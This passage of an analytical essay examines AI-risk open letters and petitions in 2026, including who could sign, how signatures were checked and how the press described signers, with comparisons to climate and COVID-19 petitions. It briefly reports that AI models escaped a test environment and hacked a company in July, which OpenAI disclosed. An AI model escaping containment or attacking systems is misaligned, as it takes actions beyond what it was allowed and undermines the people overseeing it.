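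Other critics suspected established companies of trying to keep out competitors, as critics of the 2023 extinction statement had. This suspicion is hard to test, because the request is too vague to show whom the eventual rules would favour. Limiting signatures to company staff does little to answer it, because staff often own shares in their companies and so may have the same financial interest as the executives, however many of them sign.

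In September, after the heads of several AI companies had called for a slowdown, the digital rights group Fight for the Future published *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026). Its director, Evan Greer, said that people should believe the companies when they call their technology dangerous but should not let them write the rules. She wanted lawmakers to listen to independent experts and the communities most affected. It makes sense to treat the July statement the same way, because insiders are well placed to report a danger but not to choose the regulations for their own industry.

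Two readers of Zvi's post disagreed about whether the statement would influence anyone in government. One argued that employee letters succeed when they pressure management, as when OpenAI's staff demanded that the board bring back Altman. That reader expected Washington to ignore this one, as it had once ignored physicists who opposed nuclear weapons. The other, who said they sometimes talked to policymakers, replied that officials know they are not experts and that credible public signals "give them cover" to act.

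Early responses from Congress gave the second reader some support. On 4 August, Gottheimer (2026) backed the request in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*. The New Jersey Democrat cited "serious warnings from the people building" AI tools and called for clear, mandatory rules, which the signers had not requested.

Ted Lieu, the California congressman who had signed the 2023 extinction sentence, used the new statement to argue for a bill that he and a Republican colleague had already introduced on 23 July, five days before the statement came out. According to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), published by Lieu's office, the bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow them or shut them down. It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown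 if a system could cause a catastrophe.

In September, five state legislators who had led the passage of AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California made the demand directly to the companies. *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down* (2026), by Gounardes, Bores and colleagues, uses the phrase "pace the frontier" from the employees' statement but does not mention the statement. The legislators expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, so they told the companies to negotiate a pacing agreement with one another immediately and to let outsiders verify it.

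## Public sign-on campaigns in 2026

Hardly anyone outside a few companies could sign the 2026 staff statements, but other campaigners spent the year recruiting people with no connection to the industry. In April The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a recent drive by some AI safety advocates to convince the public that superintelligent AI could end human civilisation. The advocates were sponsoring social media posts and working with online stars such as the author Hank Green. An eight-week fellowship for experienced creators had just ended in Berkeley.

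In October 2026 the Center for AI Safety, whose staff had approved every name on the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, began collecting signatures from anyone. On 8 October it announced that it had launched three initiatives in a week to mobilise creators and the music industry, among others (Center for AI Safety, 2026). On 13 October *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), an issue of the Center's newsletter, introduced Team Human, "a public movement demanding an international agreement to slow down AI".

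### Team Human

People who sign on Team Human's *#TeamHuman* site agree that "AI is moving faster than our ability to control it" and call, "alongside a chorus of experts", for a global slowdown through international agreements. The text is 24 words long, two more than the 2023 sentence, and unlike that sentence it includes a remedy. It omits the word "extinction", which appears further down the site at the end of a long list of harms.

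A demand to slow down was less likely to put off company heads than it would have been in 2023, because the heads of four leading AI companies had publicly called for a slowdown the month before. The new campaign did not need their signatures anyway. Its site links to the 2023 sentence, the superintelligence statement and *Pacing the Frontier*, relying on those lists for expert support while it seeks a large number of signatures. The organisers describe that support a little carelessly. They write of "hundreds of Nobel Prize winners, AI experts, and heads of state" behind the superintelligence statement, which a hurried reader could take to mean hundreds of laureates, although the statement's launch release announced five.

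YouTube creators are at the top of the list, where Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were in 2023. Mark Rober, who makes science and engineering videos, has 83.1 million subscribers, and the animation channel Kurzgesagt has 25.6 million. Team Human puts the creators' combined following at more than 300 million. That total counts a person once for every channel they follow, so the actual audience is smaller, but still far larger than any scientist's.

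The creators do not all share the worry in the statement. The makers of the channel Joseph's Machines signed because AI models had escaped a test environment in July and hacked a company, which is a fear about control. Lindsay Nikole signed "to protect the environment" and was also concerned about critical thinking and creativity. Jenny Hoyos wanted to fight misinformation. A global slowdown might help with all of these, so none of them was wrong to sign. But their followers will have heard different reasons for signing, and the total number of signatures will not show how many people signed for each reason.

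### Why the form has a postal code

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety had applicants confirm a work email address, because staff needed to know each person's occupation. Team Human signers enter their first and last name, email address, country and postal code. The organisers say they use the postal code to send each signature to the signer's own representative.

Sorting signatures by district makes them more useful to a campaign, since legislators have more reason to care about their constituents than about people outside their district. It also shows that a large national total can mean few signatures per district. If 100,000 American signatures were spread evenly over the 435 congressional districts, each district would have about 230.

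The method suits the United States better than Europe. Most European Union countries elect their members of the European Parliament from a single national constituency, so a postal code in Madrid does not identify a particular member. The form also lets signers choose nearly any country, although the organisers plan to deliver signatures only to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels.

A typed postal code does not prove that the signer lives there. The notice on the form explains the code and the delivery but mentions no identity check. Signers do not enter their age, and some of the creators have many young viewers, so a legislator could reasonably ask how many signers are old enough to vote.

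The organisers say they want public signatures because "governments won't act without seeing how much the public cares". In 2023 they aimed to show worried experts that other experts were worried too. They now treat expert concern as settled and want to make public concern visible, citing a poll to argue that voters are ahead of lawmakers.

In early October the form showed no signature count, so the most prominent number a visitor saw was the 300 million subscribers, who are at best potential signers. If one in a thousand signed, the total would be 300,000, more than twice the highest count the superintelligence statement has displayed. If one in a hundred thousand signed, it would be 3,000.

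The organisers promised to deliver the signatures in the autumn. No headline in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* up to 24 November announces a delivery. This is weak evidence that they did not deliver them, because a delivery might not make a headline and autumn still had weeks left.

The Center still sought eminent signers. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares went on sale, it led the MisAnthropic Statement, which draws attention to the risks the company is taking. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports over a thousand signers, including winners of the Nobel Prize, the Turing Award and the Fields Medal. The Center seems to choose its signers to fit the claim, since whether one company's research is reckless is partly a technical judgement that an audience of 83 million science-video fans cannot help to make.

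### Organisations that endorse and members who sign

Seven months before Team Human, a coalition that included the Future of Life Institute published a much longer text, the Pro-Human AI Declaration. Hardin (2026) reports in *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* that the coalition's members wrote it at several in-person workshops and met in New Orleans to ratify it. Its 33 principles, grouped under five headings, include a ban on legal personhood for AI, compulsory labels showing whether people are dealing with a bot, and criminal liability for executives responsible for certain serious harms. One principle repeats the 2025 superintelligence statement almost word for word.

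Signers of most open letters could not be expected to agree with everything in a text that long. If each signer had a 90 percent chance of accepting each principle, as assumed earlier for the pause letter, only 3 percent would accept all 33. Even at 99 percent, more than a quarter would reject at least one. But people who negotiate a text in person have a chance to remove what they cannot accept. The workshops are therefore better evidence of agreement than a web form would be, at least among the groups that sent someone.

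Hardin lists organisations separately from individuals. The individuals include Steve Bannon, Susan Rice, Glenn Beck, Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had all signed the superintelligence statement, and newcomers such as the consumer advocate Ralph Nader. The organisations are more novel. In September the declaration's site, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), displayed 42 logos, including those of the conservative Institute for Family Studies, the Progressive Democrats of America, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the American Federation of Teachers.

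An organisation's endorsement shows that whoever speaks for it has agreed to the text. The teachers' federation has well over a million members, but its endorsement is not evidence that they support the 33 principles or have heard of them. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute is an arm of the largest federation of American unions, and its endorsement does not show that the whole federation has taken a position. Adding up the members of every endorsing group would produce a very large total, made up almost entirely of people who had not signed anything.

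An endorsement is also worth more than a signature because a union has staff, lobbyists and a mailing list, and its leaders have to answer to members who object. One telephone call can confirm whether it endorsed the text. An organisation also knows how many members it has. If the teachers' union emailed the declaration to every member and reported how many signed, readers would learn what share was willing to sign, which an open petition cannot show.

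Counts of organisations need as much care as counts of people. The 42 logos include separate entries for Common Cause and its Californian branch. They also include the Future of Life Institute, which published the launch release, and at least a dozen other groups that already worked on AI or technology policy. Their support was to be expected, so the unions and religious groups are better evidence of broad support. Each logo counts as one endorser, whether it belongs to a national union or a small non-profit. In the launch release, Hardin also names the Progressive Democrats of America twice in one sentence.

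### Ekō's million signatures

The coalition left public signature gathering to Ekō, the campaign group that had also run a parallel petition for the superintelligence statement. Ekō writes in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) that the people behind the declaration asked it to help create "the largest public campaign on AI in history". It plans to deliver the signatures to policymakers and company executives, which it says will give "brave lawmakers a political mandate". *Say No To Reckless AI* sets a target of one million signatures, about seven times the highest total the Future of Life Institute has displayed for the superintelligence statement.

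Ekō collects signatures for the campaign and is also one of its 42 endorsing organisations. This is not improper, but its endorsement and the signatures collected through its forms are not independent of each other.

People who sign through Ekō agree to different texts depending on the page they use. On *Stop the Race to Replace Humans* (2026), the campaign's home page, visitors add their names to the declaration itself, with a link to the full text. On Ekō's *Pro Human Declaration*, the form has them support the declaration, "namely" its five headings. On the third version, they sign a short pledge for a future in which AI "serves humanity rather than replacing or diminishing people", which calls for protecting dignity and work and holding powerful AI companies accountable. The pledge includes neither a prohibition on superintelligence nor criminal liability, though one copy of it appears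 beside part of the full declaration.

Few people would refuse to sign the pledge, so it should attract more signatures, but each one means less. If Ekō adds all three groups together and announces that a million people back the declaration, some of that million will have agreed only to a paragraph that almost any politician could sign. Separate totals for each wording would solve the problem. Ekō could probably produce them, because the link it offers signers to share is labeled with the version they used.

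The wording around the forms may also narrow the range of people who sign. The declaration's organisers worked to bring conservatives and progressives together, but Ekō begins by attacking "billionaires like Elon Musk and Sam Altman" and then turns to energy and healthcare bills. Many conservatives could agree with that too, but it reads like an appeal to the left, and the people who respond to it are not necessarily as politically varied as the organisations on the declaration's site.

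Ekō has signers confirm that they are at least 16 but does not ask for a postal code, so it cannot show a member of Congress how many constituents have signed. Leaving it out is odd for a campaign that wants to give lawmakers a mandate, though a shorter form probably brings in more signatures. Team Human's organisers accepted the likely loss of signatures to learn where people live.

### Parliament's own petition site

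The UK Parliament runs its own petition site, whose rules campaigners cannot change. Only British citizens and UK residents may sign. Signers tick a box to confirm that they qualify, enter their name, email address and postcode, and must then click an emailed link for the signature to count. Parliament therefore checks that signers have access to the email account, much as the Leiden Declaration's organisers do, but largely relies on signers to be truthful about their citizenship or residence.

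After a petition gets five supporters, staff check it against the site's standards. Once it opens, people have six months to sign. At 10,000 signatures the government writes a response, and at 100,000 a committee of members of parliament considers the petition for a debate. Neither step obliges ministers to change anything, but campaigners know in advance what response a given number of signatures will bring. Nobody has said what any government would have to do if the Pro-Human AI Declaration reached a million signatures.

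Parliament uses signers' postcodes to publish a total for every constituency, while keeping their names private. A curated list shows every name but not where the signers live. Outsiders can also keep their own copies of Parliament's published count, and one site that does so updates its figures about once an hour, far more often than the Future of Life Institute updated its index.

### Fifty-six signatures

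In February 2026 a member of the public submitted a petition to Parliament, *Seek a global ban on superintelligence* (Woolley, 2026), which also called for an agreed path to safe AI development. It opened on 20 March and had 56 signatures by 14 July, 116 days later, or about one every two days. At that rate it would have had about 90 when it was due to close on 20 September. To get a government response, it would have needed almost 150 new signatures a day for the rest of its run, roughly 300 times its pace until then.

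The constituency map made the shortage plainer. At least 594 of the 650 constituencies had no signers, even if every signer lived in a different one. The map's colours show how a petition's signatures are distributed, not how many there are, so readers could also mistake a constituency with two signatures for a stronghold.

Woolley's petition had fewer signers in the whole country than ControlAI's statement had among British parliamentarians, at least 100 of whom had backed it. ControlAI had staff who approached politicians, whereas the petition was a page on a government website. Most people who might have agreed with the petition probably never knew it was there, so its low count is weak evidence that the British do not care about superintelligence.

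Private petition sites show the same pattern, and Americans rely on them because Congress has no equivalent of the British petition site. Kim's open letter to Congress, *PLEASE Regulate AI!*, started on 17 September on Resistbot, a service that forwards messages to officials, and had 27 signers about a week later. A longer Resistbot letter, *Enact Meaningful AI Regulation Before It’s Too Late*, had 1,394 in October. By late that month, *AI Insiders Put the Odds of Human Extinction at 10 Percent* had 29,455 on Care2, a petition company with its own audience, whose staff wrote the petition. All three asked Congress to regulate AI and mentioned the danger to humanity, so the thousandfold difference in signatures between the smallest and the largest is much more likely to reflect promotion than conviction.

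In May, a Change.org petition called *Stand with Nobel Laureates and ex-Military Calling to Ban AI Superintelligence* invited the public to join the "over 800 experts" who had signed the superintelligence statement. The petition page showed a count of 292, presumably its signatures, which would be fewer than the number of experts it cited.

Private sites can make a small total look better by choosing the goal shown beside it. Kim's letter had 27 signers and a goal of 50, and the letter with 1,394 signers had a goal of 2,000, so both seemed more than halfway to success. Measured against Parliament's threshold for a response, Kim's letter would have been 0.3 percent of the way there. Organisers who run their own sites can also leave the counter off until the total is respectable, so the totals they publish will tend to be high.

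## Scientists' petitions on climate, evolution and COVID-19

People sign on Resistbot or Care2 as ordinary members of the public, so nobody needs to check their expertise. Organisers have a harder job when they let strangers sign as scientists. Several did this in older disputes over climate change and COVID-19, and outsiders have had years to examine the results.

### The Oregon Petition

In 1998 Arthur Robinson, a chemist who ran the small Oregon Institute of Science and Medicine, circulated a petition urging the US government to reject the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty on greenhouse gas emissions. Signers agreed there was "no convincing scientific evidence" that these emissions would cause catastrophic warming. By spring the petition had 15,000 signatures, according to The Seattle Times' *Jokers Add Fake Names To Warming Petition* (1998), and critics of global warming had cited it at congressional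 hearings and on the Senate floor.

Robinson relaunched the petition in 2007. Snopes' *Over 30,000 Scientists Declare Climate Change a Hoax?* quotes the rule for signing, which admits anyone with a Bachelor of Science degree or higher "in appropriate scientific fields". In October 2016 the organisers displayed 31,487 signatures: 9,029 from people with doctorates, 7,157 with master's degrees, 2,586 with medical or veterinary degrees and 12,715 with only bachelor's degrees, the largest group at 40 percent. By the organisers' figures, about 12 percent of signers had a degree in earth, environmental or atmospheric science.

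Robinson presented all the signers as scientists. At a press briefing in 2008, a reporter asked whether any climatologists had signed, and Robinson said that 40 had, along with 341 meteorologists and 114 atmospheric scientists, who together made up less than 2 percent of the list. The reporter wrote in Science News' *When Is a Consensus on Climate Not a Consensus?* that nobody had confirmed the signers' training or asked whether they still worked in their fields.

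The degree rule produces a list of science graduates, and calling it a list of scientists gives most of the signers a standing that nobody had checked. The rule has some justification, because a physics graduate can follow much of a climate paper. Robinson argued that people with such training could see the flaws in the official conclusions.

Pranksters soon exposed how little checking there was by adding the Spice Girls singer Geri Halliwell, listed as "Dr.", and characters from Star Wars. The organisers deleted Halliwell but kept Perry Mason, who shares his name with a fictional lawyer. They said in *Explanation* (2007) that he was a real signer with a doctorate in chemistry. If so, a reviewer who deleted every name that looked like a joke would have removed a genuine scientist. Readers could not check whether Mason was real because the list did not give signers' employers.

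The best evidence about the genuine signers comes from a check by the magazine Scientific American in 2001. About 1,400 signers claimed a doctorate in a climate-related science, and the magazine drew a random sample of 30 of them. It managed to identify 26:

| Response | People |
|---|---|
| Still agreed with the petition | 11 |
| Would not sign it today | 6 |
| Did not remember it | 3 |
| Had died | 1 |
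| Did not answer repeated messages | 5 |

Only one of the 11 who still agreed was an active climate researcher. Two others had relevant expertise, and the remaining eight had signed after an informal evaluation. The magazine estimated, "crudely", that about 200 climate researchers supported the petition. Three of the 21 signatories whose fate it knew had relevant expertise and still agreed, and applying that share to all 1,400 gives 200. With so few people, the true figure could easily be anywhere from about 40 to 500. Even so, a few days of telephoning produced a better estimate of expert support than the organisers' total.

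The sample also shows that signers' consent can be weak. Of the 20 people who answered, nine either would not sign again or could not recall signing. Some may have changed their minds as the evidence grew. Others may have misunderstood what they were supporting, because the mailing included a letter from Frederick Seitz, a former president of the National Academy of Sciences, and an unreviewed paper in the typeface and layout of the academy's journal. The academy publicly denied any connection with the petition, so any scientist who signed because the academy seemed to support it was mistaken.

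### Mickey Mouse on the 2019 climate warning

Scientists who wanted stronger climate policy had similar trouble. In November 2019, *World Scientists' Warning of a Climate Emergency* (Ripple, Wolf and colleagues, 2019) declared a climate emergency with 11,258 "scientist signatories" from 153 countries. William Ripple, an ecologist at Oregon State University, had collected the names through a signing button on the university's website.

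Readers found a professor from the "Micky Mouse Institute for the Blind" in Namibia among the signatories to a declaration of a global climate crisis, along with Albus Dumbledore, the Harry Potter headmaster. The Washington Times (2019) also reported the name Araminta Aardvark, of the fictional University of Neasden. The organisers removed 34 names, leaving 11,224. Most of the 34 were duplicates, according to a statement quoted in Global News' *‘Mickey Mouse’ scratched from 11,000 scientists declaring global climate crisis* (2019). The organisers also disabled the link to the list and stopped accepting signatures for the time being.

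The deletions removed 0.3 percent of the names, so the total barely changed. The organisers said they had screened the signatures beforehand and missed a few. Mickey Mouse was among the names they missed, which suggests that nobody had read the whole list. Reading it at five seconds a name would have taken one person about 16 hours.

Critics of the warning made the same complaint that climate scientists had about the Oregon Petition. Many of the real signers described themselves as teachers, students, administrators, economists or psychologists. The complaint is fair in both cases, but Ripple and his co-authors had published their evidence in a scientific journal, where specialists could check it without relying on the signatures.

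A weaker criticism was that leading climate scientists such as Michael Mann had not signed, which the Australian blogger JoNova found strange for a warning of catastrophe. But Mann later appeared in a video explaining the six steps the warning recommends, so he does not seem to have disagreed with it.

The Alliance of World Scientists, which Ripple directs, now validates each name before displaying it and tells signers that this may take several weeks. It still accepts graduate students and scientists from any discipline, and tells them that a signature means they "generally agree" with the article. The list has grown despite the slower procedure, and the group's page shows 15,831 signatories from 167 countries.

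### The Great Barrington Declaration

In October 2020, three academics from Harvard, Oxford and Stanford published the Great Barrington Declaration, which opposed COVID-19 lockdowns. They wanted people at low risk to live normally and build immunity through infection while society protected the vulnerable. The signing form had separate categories for medical and public health scientists, medical practitioners and the general public. Within days, the declaration had about 15,000 signatures from experts and 150,000 from the public, according to The Medical Republic's *Herd immunity letter signed by fake doctors*.

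Separating the groups was sensible because it lets readers count only the experts' signatures, which was impossible with the pause letter's total. But signers chose their own category, so anyone could sign as a doctor. The Independent found a professor who claimed to be an expert in puddings, and Sky News found dozens of false names among the medical signers, including Dr Johnny Bananas and Dr Person Fakename. Somebody had also signed seven times as Harold Shipman, a British doctor who murdered his patients and died in 2004. A simple duplicate filter would have caught six of those signatures.

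The journalist Nafeez Ahmed tested the form by signing as "Mad Scientist" with an invented professorship and a false Harvard doctorate. In the Washington Examiner (2020), Phil Magness of the American Institute for Economic Research, the free-market think tank that hosted the declaration, accused its opponents of submitting hoax signatures. He was probably right that opponents were responsible. Critics of the Oregon Petition had likewise added Halliwell to show that nobody could verify the names. But supporters could also pose as doctors on the form, and they would choose more believable names.

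The institute had more reason than most to expect false signers, because its own bulletin had once promoted the Oregon Petition, which was already notorious for them. The bulletin presented the petition as the work of more than 19,000 "scientists, engineers, and scientifically savvy citizens", as the Grantham Research Institute, a climate research centre at the London School of Economics, later pointed out.

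Two White House officials cited the declaration despite its false names, on a call with reporters within days of the Sky News report, according to The Daily Beast's *White House Cites Herd Immunity Petition Signed by Fake Experts* (2020). Politicians who already favour a policy may care little about the quality of a list that supports it. Dozens of false names among 15,000 would also be well under 1 percent, and the declaration's three authors were real.

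Other scientists answered that month with the John Snow Memorandum, published in The Lancet. They called herd immunity through infection "a dangerous fallacy". They invited scientists, researchers and health professionals to sign, but had no category for the general public. The organisers gave up the chance to display a six-figure total, but readers could not mistake public supporters for specialists. This rule still depends on someone checking that signatories meet it.

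### Scientists named Steve

American creationists have long published lists of scientists who doubt evolution. The National Center for Science Education (NCSE), which defends the teaching of evolution, often received requests to compile a longer list of scientists who accept it. The NCSE could easily have done so, as R. Joe Brandon, an archaeologist, showed in 2005 by gathering 7,733 scientists' signatures in four days. The organisation explains in *Project Steve* that it refused because it did not want people to think that the longer list decides a scientific question.

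In 2003 NCSE published a parody instead. Only scientists named Steve or an equivalent, such as Stephanie, Esteban or the Finnish name Tapani, could sign. The organisers chose the name to honour the evolutionary biologist Stephen Jay Gould, who had died the year before. The list began with about 200 names and later reached 1,000, as the science journalist Steve Mirsky reported. By 2025 NCSE had announced its 1,500th signatory.

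The joke contains a serious calculation. About 1 percent of Americans have a qualifying first name, so each signer represents roughly 100 possible signers, as NCSE's *Project Steve* (2016) explains. The estimate is:

possible signers = Steves who signed ÷ share of people with such a name

For 1,500 Steves, this gives 150,000 scientists. The method works because parents name a child before the child has any view on evolution, so Steves should be about as likely as anyone else to accept it, whereas people who volunteer to sign an ordinary petition differ from those who don't.

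The 150,000 figure is still rough. The name was especially popular for American boys born in the mid-twentieth century, and most scientists of that generation were men. If 2 percent of scientists have a qualifying name, the estimate falls to 75,000. Some signers also live in countries where the name's American share does not apply.

A more serious limit is that Project Steve estimates how many scientists would sign, but not their share of all scientists. The Steves who signed also volunteered, and nobody knows how many others saw the statement and declined. The comparison with a creationist list is much stronger. A list of 1,000 scientists who doubt evolution should include about ten Steves. The ratio of ten to 1,500 is striking even if the estimated share of Steves is wrong, because the same error affects both sides. It could still mislead if one organisation recruited much harder than the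 other.

Skeptical Science's *The tricks employed by the flawed OISM Petition Project to cast doubt* estimates that 10.6 million Americans had earned degrees since the 1970–71 academic year that qualified them to sign the Oregon Petition. The 31,487 signers were about 0.3 percent of that number. This leaves no basis for claiming that most science graduates supported the petition, but it does not show that the rest rejected it, because most of them probably never received a petition card. A fair signing rate would use the number of people to whom Robinson's institute sent a card.

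### Measuring the signers' expertise

Researchers have also tried to measure how much the people on such lists know. In the best-known study, published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2010, William Anderegg and colleagues sorted 1,372 climate researchers into those convinced and those unconvinced that humans were causing most of the recent warming. Most of the convinced had contributed to a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The unconvinced had signed public statements disputing the IPCC's conclusions.

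The researchers then kept only people with at least 20 publications on climate. About 80 percent of the unconvinced had fewer than that, compared with fewer than 10 percent of the convinced. The 93 unconvinced researchers who remained made up about a tenth of the group. Scientific American reported that when the team ranked everyone by number of climate publications, only five of the top 200 were unconvinced.

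The result is strong evidence that few of the most productive climate researchers had publicly rejected the main conclusion, but weaker evidence of how much the average person on each side knew. The IPCC picks its authors partly for their publications, so a group that includes many IPCC authors will almost inevitably publish more than a group of people who signed a letter. Prolific researchers can also be wrong, though that seems less likely when nearly all the leading specialists agree.

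Some scientists who accepted the conclusion criticized the sorting. Gavin and Eric (2010), climate scientists who write for the blog RealClimate, warned that classifying people by anything beyond the policy positions they have declared themselves risks "guilt by association". Eric thought that some of the classifications in the data went too far. *Skeptical Authors on Climate Science*, a page listing the sources of that data, shows why. The sources include letters to three Canadian prime ministers, the 1995 Leipzig Declaration, which 80 scientists and 25 weathermen signed, and the interviewees in a television film, *The Great Global Warming Swindle*. Unlike someone who signs a letter, who has at least seen the text, an interviewee cannot know how the director will edit the film.

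In 2022 John Ioannidis, a Stanford epidemiologist, compared the two COVID-19 documents in the journal BMJ Open. He found that 21 of the Great Barrington Declaration's 47 main signatories (45 percent) and 15 of the John Snow Memorandum's 34 (44 percent) ranked among the most cited scientists in their fields. The memorandum's main signatories had far more Twitter followers, which Ioannidis suggested had helped make their view look dominant.

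The citation counts show that both documents had eminent supporters, which fairly answers anyone who dismissed the declaration's leading names as cranks. But Ioannidis ranked each scientist within their own field, so a highly cited specialist in an unrelated subject counted as much as an epidemiologist. The records of 81 prominent people also cannot show what most epidemiologists thought. He compared scientists' fame with their citations using the "Kardashian index", which its inventor had proposed as a joke. He had also criticised lockdowns and written research with one of the declaration's authors, which is a reason to check his choices carefully, though it does not change the citation counts.

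### Who is an expert on AI risk?

These petitions most resemble the AI statements in how signing works. Pranksters exploited weak checks on lists for and against climate policy, on a COVID-19 declaration and on the pause letter, so such lists seem vulnerable whatever their cause. Organisers have also exaggerated their signers' expertise. The Future of Life Institute once called the pause letter's 30,000 signers experts and leaders, much as Robinson had called the Oregon Petition's 30,000 signers scientists. The Oregon Petition did require a degree, unlike the pause letter.

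The AI warnings differ from the Oregon Petition in the expertise of their signatories. Robinson had to search widely to find a few dozen climatologists, while the first signatories of the pause letter and the extinction sentence included some of the most eminent researchers in AI. Critics who want to dismiss those researchers have to answer their arguments, and pointing to false names lower on the list does not do that.

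The comparison with AI fails on the question of what experts as a whole believe. Climate scientists already had an organised way of answering that question before Robinson mailed his first petition card. The IPCC had assessed the research twice, and the National Academy of Sciences could cite its own reports when it disowned the petition. Readers who distrusted every signature could therefore still find out what specialists thought. The nearest equivalent for AI is the International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, but it mostly describes how much experts disagree about the chance of losing control of advanced AI.

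There is also no agreed group of experts on AI risk whose opinions could be counted. Machine learning researchers know how the systems work, but building them is a different skill from predicting what much more capable ones will do. Safety researchers have studied the danger most closely, but many chose the subject because they were already worried. Economists, security specialists and historians of technology each know only part of what is relevant.

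The results of a study like Anderegg's would therefore depend heavily on which publications it counted. If it counted papers on catastrophic risk, researchers worried about that risk would dominate the ranking almost by definition. If it counted all papers on machine learning, Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun would all be near the top. The three won the 2018 Turing Award together for their work on deep learning, but LeCun does not share the others' fear of extinction. A ranking of climate researchers was informative because the most published were nearly unanimous, whereas a ranking of AI researchers would mainly show that eminent people disagree.

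Another difference is that scientists have since tested the climate claim made by Robinson's signers against measured temperatures, while warnings of extinction from AI are mostly about systems that nobody has built. Even a perfect record of who is qualified would therefore not settle who is right about AI.

Organisers cannot point to an agreed profession, but they can show what each signer works on. Signers who choose ORCID on the Leiden Declaration's *Sign the Declaration* page get a badge that links to their public research profile, so readers can check whether a professor studies neural networks, arms control or exercise science. A similar link would have let readers check whether the Perry Mason who signed the Oregon Petition was a chemist.

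## How news reports described the signers

Most people learn about a statement from a news report, and few open the signatory list to look up each professor's research. The reporter has to describe hundreds of signers with a general label, a total and two or three names.

Large news organisations covered the pause letter and the extinction sentence in 2023, the superintelligence statement in 2025 and *Pacing the Frontier* in 2026. The comparison below uses reports from the first two days after each launch, favouring organisations that covered at least two of the launches. It uses Reuters for three launches and the Associated Press (AP) for the superintelligence statement. Many newspapers and broadcasters reprint both agencies' stories, often under their own headlines. The articles are not a random sample, so they can show how some journalists described the signers but not how common those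 descriptions were.

### Experts, executives, public figures and employees

In the Reuters story *Elon Musk and others urge AI pause, citing 'risks to society'*, Narayan, Hu and colleagues credited the pause letter to Musk and "a group of artificial intelligence experts and industry executives". In CNN's *Elon Musk and other tech leaders call for pause*, Kelly (2023) described the signers as "tech leaders, professors and researchers". Both descriptions fit the people the Future of Life Institute had invited, but not the strangers who were already filling in its form.

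Two months later, Reuters described the signers of the extinction statement in much the same words. Its story, which the Irish broadcaster RTÉ ran as *Top AI CEOs, experts raise 'risk of extinction' from AI*, said executives "joined experts and professors". AP's story, which the Star-Advertiser ran as *AI raises risk of extinction, experts say*, referred to "scientists and tech industry leaders". Neither description covers the politicians, philosophers and entertainers on the list. The German broadcaster DW gave a fuller description, adding "other personalities" and naming Grimes and a former president of Estonia.

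The wording changed with the superintelligence statement. In *Harry and Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*, written for AP, O'Brien (2025) described the signers as a diverse group of "public figures". Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) called them "scientists and other public figures". Reuters called the signers of *Pacing the Frontier* "employees". CNN used both "employees" and "top staffers" in a story that the Los Angeles television station ABC7 republished as *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

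| Statement | Report | Word for the signers | Names in headline and first paragraph | Total near the top | Word for the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter | Narayan and colleagues, Reuters | experts, executives | Musk | more than 1,000 | open letter |
| Pause letter | Kelly, CNN | tech leaders, professors, researchers | Musk | dozens | letter |
| Extinction sentence | RTÉ, from Reuters | executives, experts, professors | Altman | more than 350 | letter |
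| Extinction sentence | Star-Advertiser, from AP | scientists, tech industry leaders | none | hundreds | statement |
| Superintelligence statement | O'Brien, AP | public figures | Harry, Meghan | none | letter |
| Superintelligence statement | Bloomberg Law | scientists, public figures | Harry, Meghan, Hinton, Bannon | none | statement |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Reuters | employees | none | more than 1,100 | statement |
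| *Pacing the Frontier* | ABC7, from CNN | employees, top staffers | none | more than 1,000 | open letter |

"Employee" is the only noun in the table that matches the organisers' rule for signing. Anyone who passed the organisers' checks for *Pacing the Frontier* is an employee, whereas reporters have to judge who counts as an expert or a public figure. Some editors still chose a more prestigious word. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) calls the signers researchers in the headline and "tech workers" in the first sentence. "Tech workers" is the safer description because the list includes a recruiter.

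Reports on the company staff also gave totals more prominence. Nolan put "More than 1,200 AI workers" in a headline, and Bloomberg used "More Than 1,100". AP's story on the superintelligence statement, in the long version that CBS News published, gives no total. The public form had only just opened, so reporters had a few hundred selected names and almost none of the public signatures that later made the statement so large. Launch coverage therefore makes a two-tier statement look much like a curated list. Organisers who want coverage of the public's signatures have to give reporters a second occasion to write about them.

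Reporters disagreed most about what to call the text, and their choice had little to do with who could sign. Most reports on the pause letter called it an open letter, although anyone could sign it and "petition" suggests something the public signs. Axios used "petition" for *Pacing the Frontier*, which was closed to the public. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* quotes Anthropic calling it a petition too. It was a petition in the older sense, because its signers were asking a government for something. Semafor also used the word for the superintelligence statement, which is addressed to nobody in particular.

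### What else changed between launches

Eight reports cannot isolate the effect of list design on coverage, because each of the four designs appears only once and the timing, text and news of the week also differed. The pause letter came out two weeks after GPT-4. The extinction sentence coincided with a meeting of American and European officials expected to discuss AI rules. *Pacing the Frontier* followed OpenAI's disclosure of the July hack carried out by its own models, which CNN mentioned in its fourth paragraph. The employees' warning about losing control of AI would probably have received less attention in a quieter month.

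Editors also vary how they describe signers. RTÉ's headline on the Reuters story about the extinction sentence credits "Top AI CEOs, experts". The Business Standard, a Bangladeshi newspaper, ran the same story under the headline *Experts raise 'risk of extinction' from AI*, which leaves out the CEOs. The Irish Examiner's version, *Artificial intelligence poses 'extinction' risk, top AI CEOs and experts warn*, includes them and makes the danger sound more certain. All three headlines describe the same list and text on the same day, so when coverage of two statements differs this much, the difference may come from the editors.

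### Famous signers and expert signers

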